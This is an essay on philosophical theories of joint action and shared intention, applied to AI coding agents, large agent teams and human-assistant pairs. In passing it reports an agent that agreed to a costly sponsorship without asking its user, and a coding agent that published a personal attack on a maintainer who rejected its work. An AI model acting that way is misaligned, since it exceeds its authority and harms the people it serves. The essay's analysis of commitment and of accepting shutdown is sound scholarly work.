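*A minimal architecture for joint action* (Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues, 2010) starts with a woman lifting a two-handled picnic basket into a car with someone else. She represents the goal, getting the basket into the boot, and her own task, raising one handle. The only difference from lifting a basket alone is that she realises her task won't achieve the goal by itself. Vesper and colleagues write this as "ME + X", where X can be another person or some other force. In the simplest cases, she doesn't need to represent the other person's task, or even think of X as someone with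 intentions.

In one experiment, two chimpanzees could reach a shelf of food only by pulling both ends of a rope at about the same time. They succeeded, and even chose the better of the available partners. On one interpretation, each may have learned only to wait until the rope went tense, which happened when the other began to pull. The experiment is therefore compatible with chimpanzees having very simple minds, but it doesn't prove that they do.

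Human adults usually represent more than the minimum needed to act together. In one set of studies, two people sat side by side and each responded to a different kind of stimulus on a screen. Each person's performance suffered just as it would have if they had been doing both tasks. They apparently represented their neighbour's task even though it was irrelevant to their own and interfered with it.

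The architecture also has two processes that work on these representations. *Monitoring* checks how far a task or the goal has been achieved. When two pianists played a duet, their timing was best if they could hear both parts and worst if each heard only their own. *Prediction* estimates what will happen in the next moment, partly by simulating the movement in one's own motor system. Professional pianists kept better time with recordings of themselves than with recordings of other pianists, presumably because their own playing was easier to simulate.

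The final component is the *coordination smoother*, anything that reliably makes coordination simpler. People can exaggerate a movement so that a partner can read it, or make their movements less variable. An object can also help, such as a basket with two handles. Smoothers are most useful when a partner is hard to observe or predict. A coding agent that always runs its copies at two in the morning is easier to work around than one that runs them at unpredictable times, even if neither represents anything about the programmer.

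This design works best for actions that last seconds. Vesper and colleagues say that theories based on intentions and beliefs are better suited to long-term planning. They don't offer their architecture as a definition of joint action. A coding agent with only these parts could represent the move to the new server as the goal and copying as its task, and know that copying alone won't be enough. It could also notice that the website had stopped working. But it couldn't foresee on Monday that switching off the old server on Wednesday would ruin the programmer's fallback.

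### Hunting a pig without common knowledge

In *creature construction*, a philosopher imagines a series of creatures and gives each a new capacity that overcomes some limit of the one before. *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal* (Butterfill and Pacherie, 2020) begins with Alphonso, who can track the goals of others' actions, for example by telling grasping from pushing, but has no idea that others have minds. Alphonso finds one of his kin pushing a boulder that blocks their path, and joins in. At first they just push, but gradually they fall into a common rhythm, as people do when they walk side by side, and rock the boulder until it gives way.

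Neither has an intention about the other. Yet their pushes are coordinated in a way that makes the boulder more likely to move, so moving it is a goal of the two sets of actions taken together. Butterfill calls this a collective goal and gives the example of swarming bees that find a nest.

Choosing a goal is harder when there are several. Alphonso's kin come across two trees with large bunches of jackfruit, and harvesting either bunch takes more than one of them. Alphonso picks a tree and starts, as if help were on its way. This makes the others more likely to notice his tree and help. If nobody comes, he gives up and tries something else.

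Alphonso can't do this with a wild pig, because it is too dangerous to attack alone. People in his position would want common knowledge that everyone is joining the hunt. He can't have that, but he can use a proxy. If the pig is making so much noise that everyone nearby must have heard it, he relies on the others to attack it too. If it is quiet, he can check whether his kin can see both him and the pig, or are reacting to both.

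This fails when two pigs are equally noisy. Alphonso's descendant Beki solves the problem by squealing at one of them. At first she squeals only out of excitement and frustration, but she later learns what effect squealing has and does it on purpose. Her kin come to use one another as "social tools". Another branch of the family lives where food is scarce and learns to hide what it finds. Creatures descended from both branches can choose whom to signal to and whom to deceive, so the skills that let them act together do not make them reliable partners.

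Software agents could use the same proxies. An alarm that goes off on every screen plays roughly the same role as the noisy pig. A coding agent could also follow Alphonso's policy for jackfruit and start copying records on the assumption that the programmer will do her part, because an unnecessary copy does little harm. Switching off the old server on the same assumption would be risky, like attacking the pig alone.

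Butterfill finds that a collective goal is not enough for joint action. The two strangers who block the aeroplane aisle have one, since each has chosen a position relative to the other so that nobody can get past. To exclude them, he suggests requiring intentions that specify collective goals. The strangers couldn't rationally have such an intention, because each believes the other isn't trying to block anything. His minimalist account therefore still relies on intentions, though less elaborate ones than Bratman's.

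### Partners who cannot plan ahead

In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow simplifies Bratman's account differently, keeping the understanding of other minds but removing the lasting plans. He does this by imagining four creatures of his own.

| Creature | What it has | What this lets it do with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beliefs, and desires that don't concern others' behaviour | Do the best it can, given what the other is doing |
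| 2 | Desires about what others do as well | Encourage the other or remove obstacles |
| 3 | Beliefs and desires about others' beliefs and desires as well | Want the other to take part willingly, and want to avoid clashing with what the other wants |
| 4 | Volitions as well, which are decisions to act now or very soon | Stick to the activity more firmly for a short time |

Creature 1 is in the position of Bratman's stranger on Fifth Avenue. Two Creature 3s can come very close to being Bratman's companions. Each wants above all that they both walk, that each walks because it wants to, and that each continues only if the other does. Each also wants to respond to the other and to do nothing incompatible with what the other most wants. All this is common knowledge between them, but they have desires where Bratman's companions have intentions.

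Asarnow argues that these desires can coordinate what the partners do and provide a framework for bargaining, as a shared intention should, but can't lead them to plan together, so two such creatures could never plan a party. He thinks they can still share agency, and supports this with an example from Bratman. Two people run into each other on 65th Street, walk and chat, and part at 59th Street. They walk together even if neither is prepared to plan anything with the other. Asarnow concludes that if short, spontaneous walks like this count as shared agency when planning agents take them, they also count when creatures without plans do.

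One might object that desires change too easily. If Creature 3 suddenly wants something else more, it can wander off without being irrational. Asarnow replies that planners also often fail to do what they intend, and we don't deny that they walked together as far as they got. For anyone still worried, he adds Creature 4, which is rationally required to choose whatever best satisfies its present desires. As long as its desires and beliefs stay the same, it would have no good reason to decide differently if it reconsidered.

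His argument is persuasive about walks, and it matters for bare language models, whose plans reach only a few words ahead. If a model has anything like desires, it and a person might write a couplet together, one line each, even without a longer-term plan. However, the argument applies only to a system that can want its partner to want something, which is quite a sophisticated state. It also doesn't extend to the database move, which takes until Friday, because partners need to plan an activity that long.

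### Choreographers and subway crowds

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, goes further and drops the requirement that the participants have any particular attitude to one another. On his analysis, people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan, and the plan helps to explain why they all conform to it. A plan here is an abstract description of how some actions are supposed to fit together, and he models it as

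P = ⟨A, G, h⟩

where A is a set of actions, G is a set of purposes, and h gives the dependencies between the actions. For the database, A would include copying the records, checking them and redirecting the website. G would contain the aim of having the shop run on the new server by Friday, and h would require the check to come after the copy. Nothing in this definition says whose head the plan is in, if anyone's.

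His main example is a ballet company of narcissists. Each dancer would rather be alone on stage and would happily perform solo if the others didn't turn up. An authoritarian choreographer has designed the dance and given each of them a part, and each intends only to dance that part. They obviously perform together, but only the choreographer intends that the company perform the dance, so the dancers don't share that intention.

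In the *central planner* mechanism, someone forms a plan, divides it up and assigns the parts to others, who carry them out. They needn't know or care what the whole plan is. For example, subway passengers who follow footprint stickers on the floor carry out a plan for avoiding congestion, even if each is only doing it for fun.

The plan also has to cause the actions in the right way. Salomone-Sehr imagines a mother who plans that her two children will each clean their room, and tells their father. He is only half listening, but the mention of cleaning prompts him to make one child clean up as a punishment for something else. The other child, who copies everything her sibling does, cleans up too. The mother's plan has caused what she planned, but the children aren't carrying it out. Salomone-Sehr therefore adds that the plan must specify how it will lead to its own execution, and must lead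 to it in that way.

In the *selection* mechanism, nobody makes the plan. Passengers leaving a packed subway car try different speeds, bump into one another, and settle on a common speed. Many speeds would have worked, but once they settle on one, anyone who departs from it gets stepped on. The plan explains why they keep to that speed. Greeting rituals may have emerged in a similar way over generations, with the easier or more pleasant ones spreading further.

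Something like this happens when two programs learn a cooking game together by reinforcement learning. Training reinforces the habits that score points, and each program's habits come to fit the other's. This is probably why such players did so badly with unfamiliar partners in the zero-shot coordination study. By Salomone-Sehr's analysis, the trained pair enacts a common plan that no one designed, provided that each program's behaviour counts as an activity. The plan is also rather brittle, because it exists only between those two programs.

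### Cooperation and coercion

In an earlier paper, Salomone-Sehr, in *Cooperation*, argues that shared intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for people to cooperate.

He argues that people can cooperate without a shared intention. In an old-fashioned firm where the director makes every decision, a worker on the assembly line can cooperate with colleagues without caring about the firm's profits, or even knowing what his own work contributes to. In a less formal example, Claude is climbing the wall at his gym when his friend Dominique starts to tell him which holds to use. He wants her to leave him alone, but he follows her instructions to avoid upsetting her. They cooperate even though only Dominique intends that she teach him.

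Two people can arguably share an intention without cooperating. Suppose two footballers, Azealia and Bryn, can score if they share the work equally or if one outshines the other, but not if both try to shine. Bryn takes advantage of this, and Azealia gives in. They may now share the intention to score by way of Bryn's outshining Azealia, but Bryn is using her. If Bryn has also threatened her beforehand, it sounds wrong to call what they do cooperation under any description.

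Salomone-Sehr concludes that people cooperate when their activities interlock in service of a common purpose and nobody undermines anyone else's agency, for instance by coercion, exploitation or deception. Two boxers in a clinch constantly adjust to each other, but on this account they aren't cooperating, because they have no common purpose.

The argument against sufficiency does little to weaken Bratman's view. Bratman himself suggested that prisoners of war might share with their captors the intention to build a bridge, and he treats cooperative activity as a special case of activity guided by shared intentions. The argument against necessity is a stronger challenge, but it depends on how much "cooperate" requires. Claude goes along with Dominique without joining in, and a defender of Bratman could say that he merely tolerates her plan. Salomone-Sehr more or less expects this reply, and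 says that if someone reserves "shared agency" for activities that enact shared intentions, the disagreement is about words, and plan-coordinated activity is still worth studying. That seems right, and it means that we can't tell from a system's success at plan-coordinated activity whether it has a shared intention.

### One lead and 999 helpers

Most teams of language agents that developers described in 2026 look more like the ballet company than like Bratman's two painters. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a lead agent can delegate research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). The teammates also coordinate with one another.

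*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger team. Anthropic had 1,000 agents write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and they finished in 28.7 hours. Their proof was one-seventh as long as an earlier one that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under a researcher's direction.

**Who makes the plan.** People chose the goal and listed 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also supplied a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. They told one agent, the lead, to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999, and told those agents to expect work from the lead. Otherwise the agents had to organise themselves.

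Each helper worked on its own virtual machine, with no internet access. It had a copy of the mathematical library and its own branch of the project, a separate version of the files that it could change freely. During the run, it could learn about its teammates only through the shared files or a shared database.

The agents used the database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. A helper that didn't understand its task was supposed to check with the lead. The program that ran the team also sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time remained, with encouragement to keep going.

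Agents claim work in the database, which helps to prevent two of them from doing the same thing. Separate branches stop them from overwriting each other's files, and a grader checks each proof that reaches the main version. Since a computer can check a proof, an agent that builds on a teammate's lemma doesn't have to trust the teammate that it is correct. The pairs of coding agents in CooperBench often had to trust what their partners told them, and this was one of the things they did badly.

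This fits the central planner mechanism closely. The lead forms a plan and divides it up, and the helpers do their tasks because the lead assigned them, which is how the plan was meant to work, though helpers could also claim tasks and share notes. The earlier team fit less closely in one respect, because any of its agents could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Its plan therefore grew in a shared graph that many agents edited, although a researcher was steering them.

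Developers have found that hierarchy suits these agents. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, making clear requests and getting clear results. They struggle when they have to deal with one another as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear ranking. Beki's kin, who use one another as social tools, would probably have the same difficulty.

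A central planner does not rule out a shared intention. Salomone-Sehr allows that dancers might carry out the choreographer's plan by sharing an intention to perform it, and the helpers knew what the team was trying to prove. But the proof would have been finished either way, so finishing it is no evidence that the helpers intended anything beyond their own lemmas. Better evidence would come from changing the situation during a run:

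| Change | A helper that intends only to do its part | A helper that intends that the team prove the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| The proof no longer needs the helper's lemma | Proves it anyway | Points this out and asks for other work |
| A teammate is stuck on a step that the helper could solve | Continues with its own task | Offers the solution or tells the lead |
| The lead stops responding | Finishes its task and waits | Works out with the others what is left and who should do it |
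| Two helpers need incompatible definitions | Keeps its own in its own branch | Looks for a definition that works for both |

The tester would need to choose changes that the prompt doesn't cover. If the prompt tells idle helpers to take the next unclaimed task, a helper that carries on without the lead is only following instructions. Changing who has authority over the plan would also matter. At present the lead can drop an approach by reassigning the helpers. If it needed their agreement to do so, and they kept to what they had agreed, the team would come closer to making group decisions of the kind described in Grosz and Hunsberger's version of SharedPlans. The central planner's decisions would then no longer explain everything the team did.

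### People choose the ends and machines the means

When people join such a team, they usually take the planner's role. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes groups of people who set the strategy while Claude carries out the work. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby offer a theory of joint action with the same asymmetry. They think some interactions between people and machines are more than tool use but less than joint action between two adults.

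Strasser and Wilby begin by rejecting two arguments that machines can't act at all. Donald Davidson held that an intention makes sense only as part of a large, coherent system of beliefs and desires. On his view, someone who intends to pour coffee must also believe, among other things, that coffee is a liquid. Strasser and Wilby reply that this makes it very hard to explain how an infant gradually becomes an adult, since the child would have to go suddenly from having no intentions to having a whole system. Searle ties mental states to biology, and they answer that biology may be only one way of realising agency.

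Strasser and Wilby see a bigger problem in Bratman's requirement that both partners intend the end. If a crazed chef forces someone at gunpoint to help make a hollandaise sauce, the two aren't truly collaborating. Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing machine intends an end, because a designer or user supplies the end. They therefore allow for asymmetrical joint actions, in which the person chooses the end and the machine works out the means. They argue that people should take the *AI-stance* towards such a partner, expecting it to be fully rational about means and to have no view about ends.

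This describes the Fermat team rather well, but the division is less clear than it looks. The 2023 paper was about systems that were rational only in the area they were designed for. Current agents work in many areas, and they sometimes seem to judge the ends people give them, as GPT-4 did when it refused to translate the instructions for an explosive. The division also depends on the level of description, since a lemma is a means to the theorem for the lead but an end for the helper that has to prove it. So the AI-stance is probably best as a default that a person drops when an agent starts to question its task.

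### Whether a thermostat qualifies

The fewer conditions an account sets for acting together, the harder it is to exclude a thermostat. The family closes the windows, the thermostat controls the heating, and together they keep the house warm as the installer planned.

Salomone-Sehr can exclude it. Even a watch has a plan in his sense, but people act together only if the plan coordinates *activities*, meaning behaviour that is intentional under some description. For this reason he leaves honeybees outside his theory, though he thinks it could be adapted to them. His account therefore requires participants to share very little, but each must still be able to act intentionally. A helper on the Fermat team needn't intend that the team succeed, but it must intend to prove its lemma, so the question of whether language agents have intentions of their own arises again for each of the 999 helpers.

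Strasser and Wilby avoid this problem differently. A person can predict what a thermostat will do from its design, without assuming that it reasons about means. If the boiler fails, the thermostat keeps signalling to it and doesn't switch to another way of heating the room. Strasser also requires social abilities, particularly anticipating what others will do and coordinating with them.

These conditions exclude an ordinary thermostat. They less clearly exclude one that learns when the family comes home and warms the house in advance, since it anticipates what people will do and adjusts to it. Stricter conditions could exclude it too, but Strasser and Wilby treat agency as a matter of degree, and on their view it seems better to put the learning thermostat near the bottom of the scale. This is harmless unless someone draws conclusions that only a richer account supports. The programmer can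 safely rely on a minimal agent to copy records on time, but she shouldn't expect it to keep the old server running because she needs a fallback. A minimal joint action doesn't require the agent to represent that need or to care whether her part succeeds.

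## Obligations between partners, and the case of a person with an AI assistant

Suppose the coding agent finds a more urgent job on Wednesday and stops copying records without telling the programmer. On Bratman's account, the agent may have been irrational, or it may never have had the intention it seemed to have. Gilbert thinks that if the two were moving the database together, the agent also owed the programmer its share of the work, and she is entitled to complain.

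### What partners owe each other

Gilbert describes Marta and José walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta can rebuke him and demand that he keep going, even if it might be kinder to ask whether something is wrong. A bystander has no obvious standing to rebuke him or make that demand. If José says he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have got her agreement first.

Gilbert explains this with her theory of joint commitment, which goes roughly as follows:

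1. People become jointly committed when they openly express their readiness for it, and this is common knowledge between them. They don't need an explicit agreement. In an example from Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange pleased glances and start working out the details.
2. They commit themselves to doing something "as a body", such as pursuing the goal of getting to the bank. Each has to act so that together they resemble a single person with that goal.
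3. The commitment takes priority over what each of them happens to feel like doing.
4. Neither can cancel it alone, unless they understood from the start that they could.
5. Each helped to impose the commitment, so each has the standing to demand that the other keep to it. For Gilbert, José's obligation to Marta is the same thing as her standing to make that demand.

Gilbert holds that partners can have a collective goal whatever their private goals are. For example, getting to the bank can be Marta and José's collective goal even if Marta plans to start a quarrel halfway there and José plans to complain about his knee. Bratman disagrees, because neither of them intends that they get there, and what they do intend would explain why the walk broke down.

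This makes Gilbert's theory less demanding for machines than Bratman's in one respect. A coding agent that replied "agreed, by Friday" but formed no plan would lack Bratman's first building block. It might still be committed by Gilbert's standard if its reply really expressed readiness.

### What a machine would need

The agent would have to grasp the commitment, treating the joint goal differently from a plan of its own by seeking its partner's release before giving it up. Much of this could be a matter of functional organisation. STEAM's pilots could end a team plan only by updating the record of what the team believed, and a runtime could block the deletion of a shared goal until both partners had released it. But such a restriction doesn't show that the agent understands the reason for it. A tester could leave a way around the restriction and see whether the agent asks the programmer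 before dropping the goal.

**Sensitivity to rebuke.** "You said the copy would be done by Tuesday" refers to something the agent has already agreed to do, rather than giving it a new instruction. Suitable responses include explaining the delay and making up for it. The agent should respond differently if it never agreed to do the copy, or if the person complaining has no part in the move. A model that apologises to anyone who sounds annoyed is responding only to tone, not to an obligation.

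**Standing to make demands.** A coding agent could easily remind the programmer that she had promised to export the customer list by noon, and stop reminding her once they had agreed to do without it. But standing is a status, and functional capacities like these aren't enough to confer it. A bystander can shout at José as loudly as Marta can without having her standing to make demands of him. In Gilbert's theory, standing comes from having helped to make the commitment. A system that could really do that would need nothing further, so the hard question is whether a language model's "agreed" expresses readiness to commit or only appears to.

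Gilbert's theory helps a tester only a little with that question, because she treats joint commitment as a basic notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that the notion may only redescribe the obligations it is supposed to explain. Critics have also called the theory circular, because expressing readiness to each other seems to be something people already do together. If they are right, a designer would have to build an agent that could act with others before it could enter its first joint commitment.

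### A quartet that disclaims all obligations

Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he explains these by ordinary moral principles. Someone may have made a promise or deliberately led a partner to rely on them. These principles don't apply in every case, such as when two people walk together for only a moment, or when one has coerced or deceived the other. In an example from the encyclopedia, a pillager and a plunderer raid a village together. The plunderer slacks off in his search for loot, but the pillager can hardly be entitled to demand that he search harder.

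Bratman also imagines a string quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest. Each insists that they have no obligations to one another, but they can still play very well together. The cellist keeps in time with the viola because she intends that they play the piece through parts that fit together, and the others have matching intentions. We can explain the performance without mentioning obligations.

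Gilbert responds to the cases of immoral and coerced joint action by saying that the obligations she means aren't moral ones. The plunderer owes it to the pillager to do his share of the looting in the sense that the pillager has the standing to demand it, even though neither of them should be looting. She says the same of people whose partners have forced them to take part.

Her theory also allows for some disclaimers. If Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together on the understanding that they will do so for as long as it suits them both, Patty can stop whenever she likes. The members of the quartet might have a similar understanding about leaving. But suppose the violist stays and deliberately plays half a beat late. If the cellist has the standing to rebuke him, the quartet had obligations after all. If all four sincerely gave up that standing, she can only point out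 that he is spoiling something he intends, or ask whether he still intends it. It would be strange to conclude that they were never playing together. A quartet of this second kind is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that acting together always involves obligations, though not to the claim that it usually does.

Gilbert's direct response to Bratman is more about reliability. *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* describes an imaginary customer, Dee, who wants human-like creatures to carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets. The Bratman firm offers creatures with the five building blocks. It can add a moral sense, but it can't guarantee that none of them will adopt Ayn Rand's views and quit whenever they like. The Gilbert firm's creatures can make joint commitments that none of them can cancel alone. Dee worries that they will be miserable, always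 expecting one another's rebukes, but the firm assures her that they will help and encourage each other when that works better, and she buys from Gilbert.

Dee has a good reason to prefer the second product, but this doesn't prove that creatures of the first kind can't act together. A creature that held its intentions firmly enough might have satisfied her too. The Bratman firm's advantage is that it builds social creatures almost entirely from parts that individual planners already have. However, Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, questions whether Bratman's theory is really the more parsimonious one.

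Gilbert evidently thinks the creatures can be jointly committed even though a firm manufactured them. However, they are committed to one another and not to Dee, who only tells them what she wants done.

### An assistant that defers

A person with an AI assistant could be in Marta's position or in Dee's. Bratman wrote about "modest sociality", his term for shared activity in small groups without structures of authority. Cila (2022) explains in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* that this excludes a symphony orchestra following its conductor. Cila still uses three features of Bratman's account (commitment to the activity, responsiveness to each other and readiness to help) to write eleven questions for designers of AI partners.

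Those features are useful to a designer, but a user and an assistant are not equals. Developers train assistants to do what users ask. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to build systems that are "subordinate" and controllable. Bratman's restriction leaves such pairs outside his account, but it doesn't imply that they can't share an intention. Gilbert deals with authority more directly. On her account, one person's decisions can jointly commit a group, as long as everyone in it has openly expressed their readiness for that person to decide.

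Authority in such a pair can also vary from one question to the next. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability, Yiheng Yao (2026) separates control over what to do from control over how to do it. Usually the person controls the first and the agent the second. But in *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented, so the model supplied the content and the lawyers acted on it.

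Another of Yao's cases shows the limits of general deference. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay that, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent was pursuing the goal he had given it, but it should have asked him before deciding something he would have expected to decide himself.

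Yao argues that such agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, because they adjust to feedback and divide goals into steps but lack intentions about what "we" will do. The warning to users is sensible, since people who believe they have a partner check its work less. But Yao's only citation for the claim that current systems lack such intentions is a 2004 paper, which isn't evidence about systems built two decades later. The term "functional illusion" is also ambiguous. If an agent only appears to adjust to its user's plan, the adjustment is an illusion, and changing her plan without telling the agent should expose it. But if the agent's own plan changes when hers does, at least that function is real.

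### Whether the user's intention depends on the assistant's

A well-designed coding agent meets its half of Bratman's fourth building block, persistence interdependence, when it drops its plan because the programmer has given up the move. It is less clear whether her intention depends on the agent's in the same way.

The person moving the database may well need the agent's help, if she can't copy everything by Friday on her own. She has probably promised the agent nothing, and she probably isn't using it to make the work more enjoyable than doing it alone.

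Even then, her intention may depend only on the agent's work, and not on what the agent intends. Someone moving house may need a van and will change the plan if it breaks down, but the van intends nothing. One way to tell is to ask whether she would react differently if the agent dropped the plan than if it crashed. She would try to persuade a human colleague who lost interest in the move, but would look for someone else if he fell ill. She might just restart the agent in either case.

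It also matters whom the programmer means by "we". On Bratman's account, an intention that we act specifies who "we" are. If she means herself and this particular agent, with its plan file and its notes on the shop's odd record formats, then her intention can't outlast the agent's. If she means herself and whichever agent is available, she can replace it on Wednesday and keep the same intention, so the agent's intention depends on hers but hers doesn't depend on the agent's. People who start a fresh session for every task are probably closer to the second case. Someone who has worked for months with an assistant that remembers their projects may be closer to the first.

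One-sided dependence weakens the case for a shared intention but doesn't rule one out. Bratman uses mutual dependence to explain how each partner can intend something that is partly up to the other. That explanation doesn't cover an agent whose intention makes no difference to the programmer's, but the agent may still be able to predict what she will do. According to the encyclopedia, Bratman suggested in 1997 that a reasonable prediction can be enough. For example, someone can intend to tan at the beach this afternoon if they reasonably expect sunshine, even though the weather isn't up to them. Ludwig also suspects that the fourth block isn't necessary.

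### Being stopped at any moment

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models and opened it to public consultation. The 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

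An agent that accepts being stopped can still have lasting intentions, because stopping an agent doesn't necessarily end its plan. A person who falls asleep still intends to finish the job. If the programmer halts the agent on Tuesday and restarts it on Wednesday, and it resumes the copy where it left off, its plan has survived. If she halts it because she has abandoned the move, the plan ought to lapse, as Bratman's condition requires. The case is more awkward if an administrator shuts the agent down for good while the programmer still wants the move, because the agent's intention then ends before hers does. But Bratman's condition holds only "other things equal", and a shutdown by a third party seems to violate it no more than a human partner's sudden illness would.

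Gilbert's theory seems to conflict with the rule, because it doesn't normally let one partner cancel a joint commitment alone. But Gilbert allows one party to make clear at the outset that they are ready to end the commitment as soon as the other is. We could treat an agent designed to accept a stop as having agreed in advance. The programmer then doesn't wrong the agent by stopping it, and the agent still owes her its work until she does. The agent can warn her that stopping partway through the copy will corrupt the records, and then stop.

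The rule about failing a task also fits Gilbert's observation that people who can't go on say so, and that their partners are expected to accept it. An agent that can't finish the copy without breaking a rule could likewise stop, as long as it tells the programmer.

An employee is in a similar position in some ways. Her employer can call off a project at any time and expect her to stop work on it. In another of Bratman's (2008) examples about Ayn Rand's admirers, two of them sing together after each has said "no obligations". Bratman credits Daniel Markovits with comparing this to employment at will, an American doctrine under which either side can generally end the job whenever it likes. The assistant differs in an important way, because it usually can't resign. The employee also agreed to the job and has a life outside it that her employer doesn't direct.

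These differences matter a lot for whether the arrangement is fair, but less for whether the two share an intention while it lasts. An employee who can't afford to resign may still share an intention with her boss to move the database together by Friday. Developers trained the agent to be agreeable, but that doesn't seem decisive for Gilbert, since she thinks even people forced into a joint activity have obligations to their partners.

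An assistant that gave up too easily would be less committed than the employee. Suppose the programmer remarks on Tuesday that she sometimes wonders whether the move is worth the trouble, and the agent immediately deletes its plan, though she hasn't decided anything. A good employee would carry on, or ask. An agent can accept being stopped and still be committed, but only if it keeps going until someone with the authority to stop it does so.

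### Whether we collaborate with what we design

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson think that "collaboration" is the wrong word for what people do with AI systems. CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, summarises their two reasons on its page *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). The first is that collaborators have similar status, or at least behave as if they do, because each is capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or responsibility. The second is that at least one human always chooses a machine's ends, even if the machine has a lot of freedom in choosing the means.

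The other part is political, because that human's interests may differ from those of the person working with the machine. Most people's AI "co-workers" will belong to their employer, which makes the machines an extension of capital rather than labour. Talk of colleagues obscures this, as when Bieber and Unruh (2025) call AI agents that form plans and deal with workers "artificial colleagues".

One can object that collaborators don't need similar status. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, point out that we can partner with children, and even with animals in farm work. People can also collaborate when someone else chooses the ends, as workers on an assembly line do. Evans and her colleagues could reply that those workers still choose ends in the rest of their lives.

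Whether humans always choose a machine's ends is also less clear than it was in 2023. In one of Yao's cases, from February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose changes and write a blog, and apparently didn't see the post before it went out. The operator chose the broad aim, but nobody seems to have chosen the attack. This is evidence that humans don't always choose a machine's ends, but it doesn't make the agent anyone's collaborator.

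The political point survives these objections and can be put in Bratman's terms. Suppose the shop's owner has told the coding agent to record how long the programmer takes over each step, and the programmer doesn't know. The agent then has a plan that affects her and that she can't discover, so the two no longer have their relevant intentions out in the open. If she did know, she might refuse to work this way. An equally secretive human colleague would cause the same trouble, so the problem comes from hiding the instructions and would disappear if the owner disclosed them.

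Some of the disagreement is about words. Schmidt and Loidolt use "collaboration" for something quite modest. They distinguish four kinds of interaction, mainly by whether the machine and the person share a goal and whether people have anticipated everything the machine might do.

| Kind of interaction | What defines it | An example from the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Each has its own goal and takes the other's activity into account | Another department's backup program avoids the hours when the copy runs |
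| Collaboration | They share a goal that a person set, and people have anticipated everything the machine can do | A script copies the records in a fixed order |
| Cooperation | They share a goal that a person set, but people have not anticipated everything the machine can do | The coding agent works out how to make the copy |
| Social partnership | The two are broadly on a par, and each can count as an end in itself | A human colleague shares the work |

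Schmidt and Loidolt count collaboration and cooperation as weak forms of partnership that involve joint action in a basic sense. They reserve joint commitment for social partners, because such partners expect not to be treated purely as tools and can betray each other by disappointing that expectation. They hold that a social partner must be capable of being an end in itself, and they don't think a user's attitude can make something one. They also think a commitment without any experience behind it would only mimic the human kind, an objection that applies to functional accounts in general.

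This scheme gives Evans and her colleagues most of what they want, because it separates people from machines at the top level, but it is too coarse to help much in analysing shared intention. If an agent reads that the programmer needs the old server, it counts as "cooperating" whether it still switches the server off on Wednesday or moves that step to Friday. In both cases it is working towards a goal she set, using methods nobody fully anticipated.

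### Feeling committed to a machine

People can feel that they owe something to a machine. In an experiment published in 2019 by Székely, Michael and colleagues, people played a version of the computer game Snake that became increasingly boring. They believed their partner was a humanoid robot connected over the internet, and they could end each round when they liked. They played for longer when the robot seemed to have put effort into its part. Psychologists call this feeling of obligation a sense of commitment, and measure it by how long someone persists after an activity stops being enjoyable.

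Liking a machine as a partner is different from feeling committed to it, but it also depends on more than results. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people played a new decision-making game alongside various AI agents. An agent's measured productivity did not strongly predict whether people preferred it. They tended to prefer agents that they rated as good collaborators, that took account of their intentions and that left them something meaningful to contribute. They minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it.

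Neither kind of reaction is strong evidence about the machine's internal organisation. In the Snake game, people responded to signs of effort, and a designer can add such signs to a program that makes no effort. Schmidt and Loidolt similarly argue that developers give robots human features partly so that users will trust them, and that users then project onto the machine the goodwill they would expect from a person. To test whether these reactions depend on the machine's internal organisation, researchers could give people two agents that look and talk alike, only one of which keeps a plan and adjusts it to theirs. If people felt equally committed to both, their feelings would not show which one had the plan. Even if they felt more committed to the agent with the plan, they might only be responding to how well it performed.

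However, the feelings are evidence about the human partner. Suppose the programmer stays late on Thursday to finish her part because the agent appears to have worked hard on its part. She is now less likely to drop the move while the agent seems to be continuing with it. Her intention therefore has some of the dependence it lacked when she regarded the agent as replaceable, but it depends on what she takes the agent to intend, and she may be wrong about that.

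## Whether the right functional organisation would be enough

Suppose engineers improve the coding agent until it has every part that Bratman's account requires, all working properly. On a purely functional account, the agent and the programmer would then share an intention to move the database. Several philosophers would deny this, or would want to know more before agreeing.

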